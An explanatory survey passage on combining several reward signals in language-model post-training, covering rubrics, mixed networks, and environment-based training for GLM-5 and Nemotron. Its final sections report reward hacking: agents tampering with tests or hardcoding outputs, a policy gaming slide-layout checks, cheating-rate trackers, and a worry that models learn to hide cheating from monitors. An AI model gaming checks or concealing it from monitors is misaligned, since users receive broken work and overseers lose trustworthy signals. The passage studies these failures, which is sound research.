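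Later methods handle the limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit, and aims to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method adjusts the balance while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights.

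### Mixing separately trained models

With a weighted sum or a limit, developers have to choose the trade-off before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postponed the choice. They trained one copy of a language model on each reward, starting from the same model, and then averaged the copies' internal weights:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

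Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define the two trained networks, and λ is the share given to the first. The result is one network, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two. A developer can try many values of λ without further training.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces nonsense. It works here because both copies start from the same trained model and stay close to it. In the researchers' tests, the mixed network scored at least as high on each reward as the average of the two copies' scores, weighted in the same proportions. The researchers didn't expect this to hold for networks trained from scratch.

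For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. The mixed networks offered about the same range of trade-offs as separate networks, each trained on a different weighted sum. On a measure of the remaining shortfall, where lower is better, mixing got 0.367 and repeated training got 0.340 for news summaries, compared with 1.176 and 1.186 for Reddit summaries.

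The guarantee covers only preferences that are weighted sums of the rewards. In the earlier example, no weighted sum represents a user's preference for partial help. A mixed network might still write answers that partly satisfy both criteria, but its average scores wouldn't be enough to tell whether it did this or switched between extremes.

### Scoring errors where they occur

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, separated criteria and also tied each score to a particular part of an answer. Annotators read answers to factual questions, together with the passages the answers should draw on. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text within sentences, marked false or unverifiable claims, and noted whether the whole answer left out important information. Each of these three kinds of error had its own reward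 model.

The policy received a relevance reward after each part of a sentence, a factual reward after each sentence, and a completeness reward at the end. The combined reward for the word or word fragment at position $t$ was

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\ \sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j),$$

minus the drift penalty. Here $T^k_j$ is the position where segment $j$ ends, and $w_k$ is the weight of error type $k$. Suppose an answer starts by falsely saying that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly says that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence might earn 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, and the second 0.3 and 0.5.

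A simpler experiment isolates the benefit of scoring each sentence. To make a model less toxic, the researchers rewarded each sentence for how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the reward for the whole text, so any advantage over rewarding only the whole text comes mainly from learning which sentences changed the score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with a single reward for the complete text.

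For the factual questions, training with separate rewards produced answers with fewer errors of each type than ordinary RLHF. Annotators compared 200 pairs of answers for completeness and preferred the separate-reward answer in 19.5% of pairs and the ordinary RLHF answer in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, they preferred the separate-reward answer in 30.5% and the ordinary RLHF answer in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Annotators also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better, and both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question.

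The three rewards balanced one another. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, and its answers became nearly 80% longer. Without the factual reward, it gave short answers with made-up content.

### Protecting a smaller group of annotators

Separate scores can also represent different people. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short for a group with unusual preferences. Their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's share of the annotators falls. They then used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences, and trained one reward model on both groups' choices.

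| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one majority, the reward model already did slightly worse than chance for the minority.

The method infers which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with two reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that better predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeats the last two steps. In the simulation, every annotator was in the correct group after four rounds. The policy is then trained, with each update using the reward of whichever group currently scores lowest.

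GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging for one group and 60.0% when judging for the other. A policy trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one majority won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. That comparison favors the new method, whose reward models came from an evenly split pool. Pooled training on an even split won 56.0% and 52.0%. The test had only 50 prompts, so the new method's eight-point lead over evenly split pooled training for the second group amounts to about four answers.

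Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores from different reward models. Pairwise comparisons don't determine each model's zero point, so developers need a convention for putting the groups' scores on one scale. Annotators may also not divide neatly into the number of groups the developer chose in advance.

In the Pell Grant example, this method could protect the students who need information about the grant if enough of them compare answers for the algorithm to find them. It still uses each group's average reward, so it would also rank the policy that complies or refuses at random (0.5 for each group) above the one that gives partial help (0.4).

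### Rubrics

The methods above use a few broad criteria for every prompt, but a rubric can list criteria specific to one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions, where a program often can't check an answer as it can in mathematics.

For each of about 40,000 prompts, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, usually working from a reference answer. A judge had to be able to check each item without outside knowledge. The model labelled each item "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", and phrased pitfalls so that an answer earned credit for avoiding the mistake. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the policy's answers against the rubric.

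The researchers tried two ways of turning the items into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge checked each item separately, and the reward was

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one mark out of ten. A rubric with a single item that checks the final answer is the same as the outcome reward used for mathematics.

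Take an invented rubric for a question about chest pain.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency help | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |
| Avoids advising the user to wait | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

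Answer A leaves out the most important advice and still gets the same reward as answer B. A developer who notices this problem could give essential items more weight, or set the reward to zero whenever an answer misses one.

Compared with training on a judge's mark without a rubric, the best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

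| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparing the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about eight points, and adding both raised it by twelve. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on them. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence that the policy had learned something more general. Using the same rubric for every prompt worked less well because it missed what each question required.

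The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to checkable rewards, even in mathematics, because they can penalise a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

Other researchers write the items after looking at the answers. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to list the differences between two answers, set aside differences of style such as length, and turn the rest into a rubric for that pair. In the training examples, a model wrote the rubric from the list of differences without seeing the answers, so that it couldn't invent criteria to justify a favourite. The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 81.1% on two tests of reward models, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024.

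### Comparing answers item by item

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, argue that adding up separate marks hides how answers differ, as it did with the chest pain answers. In their method, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and a judge compares every pair of answers on every rubric item. Each answer then gets a win rate for each item, which is a Borda count for that item rather than for overall preference.

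The method then gives each item a weight. An item counts for more if the eight answers differ on it and if it doesn't duplicate other items, and the program mixes this weight with the importance that the rubric's writer assigned. Finally, it takes the best weighted result on every item as an ideal answer and the worst on every item as its opposite. With $D^+$ for an answer's distance from the ideal and $D^-$ for its distance from the opposite, the reward is

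$$r=\frac{D^-}{D^++D^-}.$$

Suppose two items have equal weight and the win rate on each ranges from 0 to 1. An answer with win rates of 0.75 and 0.75 gets a reward of 0.75, while one with 1 and 0.5 has the same average but gets 0.69. Among good answers, then, balanced ones get higher rewards. Among poor answers, uneven ones do: an answer with 0.25 and 0.25 gets 0.25, while one with 0.5 and 0 gets 0.31. An answer with 1 and 0 gets 0.5, the same as one with 0.5 on both.

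In tests of open-ended writing and question answering, a model trained this way averaged 63.0 out of 100. The best competing method scored 61.8, and a plain weighted average of the same win rates scored 59.8. Scoring each answer separately instead of comparing pairs lowered the result to 57.9, so the pairwise comparisons mattered more than the distance formula. The same language model served as judge in training and in the tests, so part of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. The method also requires many calls to the judge. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and checking five items for each pair takes 140 calls. Asking about all the items in one call per pair lowered the score only to 62.2.

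### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge makes mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge known biases to see when a policy began to exploit them. Even a judge that picks the right answer may have poor reasons, since it can often guess correctly between two answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct choices by leading AI judges came with a flawed critique.

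Better judges don't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. The chest pain rubric, for example, has no item that penalises false claims about medicines, so adding them wouldn't lower a policy's score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case from medical training with a strong judge. When leading models compared the trained policy with the original using the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same kind of models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These were AI judges, so the result doesn't settle which policy a doctor would prefer, but it shows how much judgments based on a rubric can differ from judgments of overall quality.

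*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests detecting this during training by grading some answers with both the training judge and a stronger one, and treating a growing gap between their scores as a warning. To address the problem, it randomly leaves out some rubric items at each training step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs weak items before training.

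Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that no fixed rubric stays reliable, because the policy changes in response to it. The policy may learn tricks the rubric doesn't cover, or its answers may all come to score about the same, which leaves an algorithm like GRPO with little difference to learn from. After every five training steps in their method, a language model reviews recent answers and their scores. It can propose changes to the rubric's items, how a judge scores them or how the scores are combined. A program then tests each proposal on the same answers and keeps it only if it fixes the problem without spoiling scores that were already sensible.

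How an answer is scored matters as much as which items are scored. If a policy starts inventing statistics, adding an item about evidence may barely lower an otherwise high score, while a direct deduction for invented figures would lower it sharply. According to Li and colleagues, marks on a scale tend to bunch together, checklists give little information, deductions can be too harsh, and the result of a comparison depends on the other answer. The method improved the starting policy by 2.1 points on writing and 4.8 on role-play, and it outperformed four other methods with all three judges used for testing.

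### Who sets the trade-off

All these methods still combine their scores into one number. Reinforcement learning needs a single signal for whether to make an answer more or less likely, and separate scores don't provide one when they disagree. Critics can therefore object that separate scores only move the single-score assumption to the combining rule, where somebody still has to decide how much harm to accept for a gain in helpfulness.

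Developers can, however, read and change an explicit rule. When InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers, each made their own judgment about how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness. To change that balance, OpenAI would have needed new rankings. Meta could change the 0.15 threshold by editing one line of code and retraining, and readers of the paper can object to it. Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the decision to engineers and makes it harder for others to examine. Their mixed networks let people compare the results of different trade-offs before choosing one.

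This reply works best for simple rules, which haven't always given the best results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the implicit version did better overall than the explicit one, even though nobody can see how the judge arrives at its score. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, and leave the choice to developers. In *MatrixReward*, an answer's reward depends on the seven other answers in its group. In *EvoRS*, a language model can rewrite the rule hundreds of times if the training run is long enough. A person can read any single rubric, but 40,000 prompts with 7 to 20 items each make 280,000 to 800,000 items, more than any team is likely to check.

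Even when a weight is simple, researchers can't tell from its value how it will affect the policy. Wu and colleagues tried three values for the relevance weight and kept the other two weights fixed.

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Average length of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 110 |

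Raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter and less accurate, apparently because the relevance model penalised background information from the source passages, which had helped the policy get its facts right. The researchers knew the weights from the start but had to train all three policies to learn their effects.

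## GLM-5 and training in environments that respond

Reward models and rubric judges score an answer after the policy has finished it. By 2026, developers were also training policies in environments, which are programs that carry out a model's actions and return the results. A policy working on a code repository can open a file, change it, run the tests and read the error messages before deciding what to do next. The reward often comes from a check with a definite result, such as whether the tests pass. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of an NVIDIA language model, describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training.

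GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, came out in February 2026. Its developers, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describe each training stage in a technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).

### Where GLM-5's rewards come from

After training GLM-5 to imitate examples, the developers ran three stages of reinforcement learning, then a final stage to restore abilities that training on one goal after another can weaken.

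| Stage | Episode | What comes back during the episode | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | One problem and one solution | Usually nothing, sometimes tool results | Judge models or checking programs: right or wrong |
| Agentic | One task and the agent's whole run | Command output, test results, web pages | One reward per run, from a check of the result |
| General | Apparently one prompt and one answer | Apparently nothing | Fixed rules and two kinds of reward model |
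| Restoring abilities | One prompt and one answer | Nothing | No reward: earlier versions of the model serve as teachers |

In the reasoning stage, the policy wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The developers chose mathematics and science problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models could. To speed up improvement, they also removed the algorithm's KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts. That limit probably matters less here because a correct number is still correct if the solution is unusual, whereas in RLHF the limit keeps answers close to those that the reward model can score reliably.

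For the agentic stage, the developers collected real bug reports and feature requests, along with the code changes that resolved them. They built more than 10,000 working software environments in nine programming languages, each with two sets of tests. The first set fails before the change and passes after it, so it checks whether the agent solved the problem. The second set passes before and after the change, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. Other tasks took place on the command line or required searching the web.

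The general stage had three aims: answers without errors, answers that feel empathetic and natural, and high quality in tasks such as translation or role-play. Fixed rules scored whatever they could express. Outcome reward models gave steady scores, but the developers found them easier for a policy to exploit. Generative reward models, language models that write an evaluation or a score, were harder to exploit but less consistent. The developers don't report what data they used to train either kind. Pairwise comparisons are a plausible source for a quality like empathy, but the labels could also have come from AI judgments. The developers also used answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written answers tends to make a model verbose and formulaic.

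The last stage replaced the reward with a comparison between the policy and its earlier versions. For each word or word fragment, the weight in the update was

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{word})}{\pi(\text{word})}.$$

If the teacher gives a word probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.25, the weight is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and training makes the word more likely. Any preferences that shaped the teacher therefore carry over to the final model without anyone scoring answers again.

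### Preference scores in other 2026 recipes

NVIDIA moved its preference stage during 2026. In April, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described a main stage with verifiable rewards in many environments, a separate stage for software tasks, and then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. NVIDIA separated the software tasks because those runs are slow and would have delayed the others. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single verifiable-reward stage that covered chat and safety as well as mathematics, search and code.

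By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described running both methods at once. Each training example goes either to a program that checks it or to a reward model, depending on the kind of task. A test result of 1 and a preference score of 1 mean different things, but the two scales don't have to match because the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an algorithm like GRPO compares an answer only with the others in its group.

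Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how developers went from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes with many specialist models. When a model is trained on mathematics, code and agent tasks together, improving at one eventually makes it worse at another. Several developers therefore train a specialist for each area, then train one general model to imitate them all. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, has more than ten specialists. Lambert and Timbers note that not all developers do this, and they list GLM-5 among the models trained in stages by capability.

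Using specialist models relaxes the single-score assumption across areas of work, because nobody has to combine scores for proofs and conversation, but each specialist still trains on a single score.

### One step or many

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formally describe the difference between the two kinds of training in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The third column below adds GLM-5's agentic stage to their comparison.

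| | Preference-based training | Agentic training | GLM-5's agentic stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | One prompt | Many situations, each only partly visible | A repository, command line or set of web pages |
| Actions | Text | Text and actions such as tool calls | Text and tool calls |
| After an action | The episode ends | The situation changes, perhaps unpredictably | Files change and tool results arrive |
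| Reward | One score | A reward for the task, and possibly for steps | One reward for the whole run |

In the first column, the problem is the contextual bandit of standard RLHF. In the second, the reward at step $t$ is

$$R(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}r_{\text{task}} & \text{when the agent completes the task,}\\ r_{\text{sub}}(s_t,a_t) & \text{for progress at a step,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

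GLM-5's agentic stage has no $r_{\text{sub}}$. As in GRPO, the update weights each run by how far its reward is above or below its group's average. It skips text that came from the environment, such as error messages, because the policy didn't generate it. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording each step separately, with the agent's observation, its action, the result and any reward, so that developers can also attach rewards to single steps.

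"Partly visible" means that the agent sees only what its tools return. A repository may have thousands of files, and the agent reads a few. It may also lose access to what it has read. When GLM-5 searched the web, the developers replaced tool results more than five rounds old with a note that they had been left out. This raised the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 55.3% to 62.0%, because very long histories made it less accurate.

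### A rounding bug in four tool calls

Take an invented bug in the code of an online shop. A customer buys three items at $1.18 each with 10% off. The total should be $3.19, but the code rounds each discounted price down to $1.06 before adding, so the customer pays $3.18. An agent works on the bug as follows:

1. It searches the code and finds that the checkout page uses a shared function called `round_price`.
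2. It edits `round_price` to return the exact price, $1.062. The checkout page still rounds the total.
3. It runs the checkout test, which now gives $3.19 and passes.
4. It runs all the tests. The invoice test fails, because invoices use the same function and now list an item at $1.062.

The agent now has to notice the new failure, trace it to its edit in step 2 and change the checkout page instead. If it stops after step 3, it submits code that fixes one page and breaks another, and the second set of tests catches this.

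An annotator comparing the edit in step 2 with another would see a short, sensible change that fixes the reported bug. The edit would be right if only the checkout page used the function. Its value depends on files that the annotator can't see and on what the agent does next, and a score for the edit alone leaves out both.

A reward for the whole run can credit early actions. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts. In eight of them it first searches for every page that uses `round_price`, and six of those succeed. In the other eight it edits the function immediately, and two succeed. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.5, so each successful run gets a weight of +0.5 and each failed one −0.5. The average weight is $(6\times0.5-2\times0.5)/8=+0.25$ for the search and −0.25 for the immediate edit. Training therefore makes the search more common, even though it produces no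 code and might look worthless as an answer.

Every word in a run still shares one weight, as in R1's training. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a second model's estimate of the final reward changed during 2,048 runs of a search agent, with about eight turns each. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the estimate. The paper's method therefore assigns credit mainly by turn, with smaller adjustments for words within a turn. On search, tool use and automation tasks, it did better than the standard methods it was compared with.

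In NVIDIA's study, Nemotron 3.5 Super wrote its own test or scratch files more often after reinforcement learning on software tasks, and its score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. Before this training, it often forgot a requirement or ran checks that missed its mistake.

Even a repository that responds to the agent's actions is usually reset before the next task. To test what happens when it isn't, the GLM-5 developers turned series of related code changes from real projects into chains of tasks. They kept the agent's edits from one task to the next and later reran the tests for earlier tasks. GLM-5 completed 52.3% of tasks in these chains and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 61.6%, although the two scored almost the same on separate server-side tasks (25.8% and 26.9%). The developers attribute the larger gap to errors that build up along the chain, when a poor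 edit silently breaks the tests for a later task. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure this effect.

### What the environment settles

The environment removes the no-dynamics assumption for anything it simulates. Files stay changed and commands have effects, so the policy learns to deal with the results of its own actions. The environment also relaxes the short-horizon assumption, but only up to the end of the run. A change that passes every test but makes the code harder to maintain still gets full reward, because the maintenance happens after the run ends.

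Training environments usually don't include the person who asked for the work. Zhang, Geng and colleagues define text output as an action that leaves the environment unchanged. That fits a comment in a program, but advice changes what people believe and do, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. Simulated users can stand in for the missing person, but they have the weaknesses that appeared in the shopping experiments. The GLM-5 developers tested their model on conversations with simulated customers, and had to rewrite the customers' instructions because some customers left before the agent had finished.

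Tests also remove much of the need for the independence assumption. Fatigue doesn't affect them, and the same code normally gets the same result. The GLM-5 developers discarded runs in which the test environment crashed for reasons unrelated to the policy. A mistake in the test itself is worse because it affects every run in the same direction, like a bias shared by annotators, so with more runs the policy only learns to fit the mistake more closely.

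Training on longer episodes isn't always necessary. The original Nemotron 3.5 Super often followed the latest message in a conversation and forgot a condition from an earlier one. NVIDIA trained one version only on single requests with several constraints, and its score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, rose by 8.3 points. Learning to track constraints within one request also helped in conversations.

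The harder limit is that someone must be able to write the check. The GLM-5 developers discarded search questions with more than one right answer, which is sensible for a test but rules out most questions about how to live or what to write. They also had an AI agent test websites by clicking through them, and its verdicts matched human experts' on 94% of 130 items. Most of the disagreements were about whether something looked good rather than whether it worked.

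Some matters of taste have measurable parts. To train GLM-5 to make presentation slides, the developers rewarded correct spacing, readable layouts and the absence of odd blank areas. The share of pages with exactly the right proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons. GLM-5 is also newer and larger, so the improvement can't all be credited to these rewards. Tone, tact and humor have fewer measurable parts, and to judge them developers still depend on people's preferences or on models that imitate those preferences.

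### Passing the check without doing the task

During slide training, the policy learned to cut off text that didn't fit and to manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the layout measurements but spoiled the slides. The developers closed these loopholes in the program that drew and measured the pages. Someone has to notice such a trick before it can be fixed, but correcting a program is then easier than correcting a reward model, which would need new training data.

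An agent could cheat on the shop bug in similar ways. It could make the checkout page return $3.19 whenever it sees three items at $1.18, or rewrite the test to expect $3.18. Either change would pass a weak check and leave other customers paying the wrong price. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with shortcuts of this kind, such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from information around the task, or tampering with the grading functions.

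Models can take such shortcuts without misunderstanding the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes several models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models responded that users wouldn't want this and rejected the strategy. The US standards agency NIST warns evaluators that a model may learn during training to look for loopholes and then exploit them in tests.

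The safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to measure this habit among others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model often learns to cheat in training, when it is rewarded for passing a check and finds a way to pass without doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) were among the worst. The Z.ai model may be newer than GLM-5, and the figures don't show how much of any model's cheating comes from verifiable rewards, because developers' training recipes differ in many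 ways.

The low rates show that training on checks doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. But agents get many opportunities to cheat in a day, and Gray Swan says that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. Over 50 independent opportunities, an agent would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once if its rate were 0.8%, and an 88% chance if it were 4.1%.

Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, at 11%, and Grok has 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude Opus 5.5's rate on Gray Swan's tracker is 4.1%. Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored CheatBench, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Mazeika also worried that training environments may teach models to avoid the monitors that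 watch for cheating. Rewarding a model only when its cheating goes unnoticed can teach it to hide the cheating, much as the loan model in the MONA experiments learned to hide nationality in the tone of a summary.
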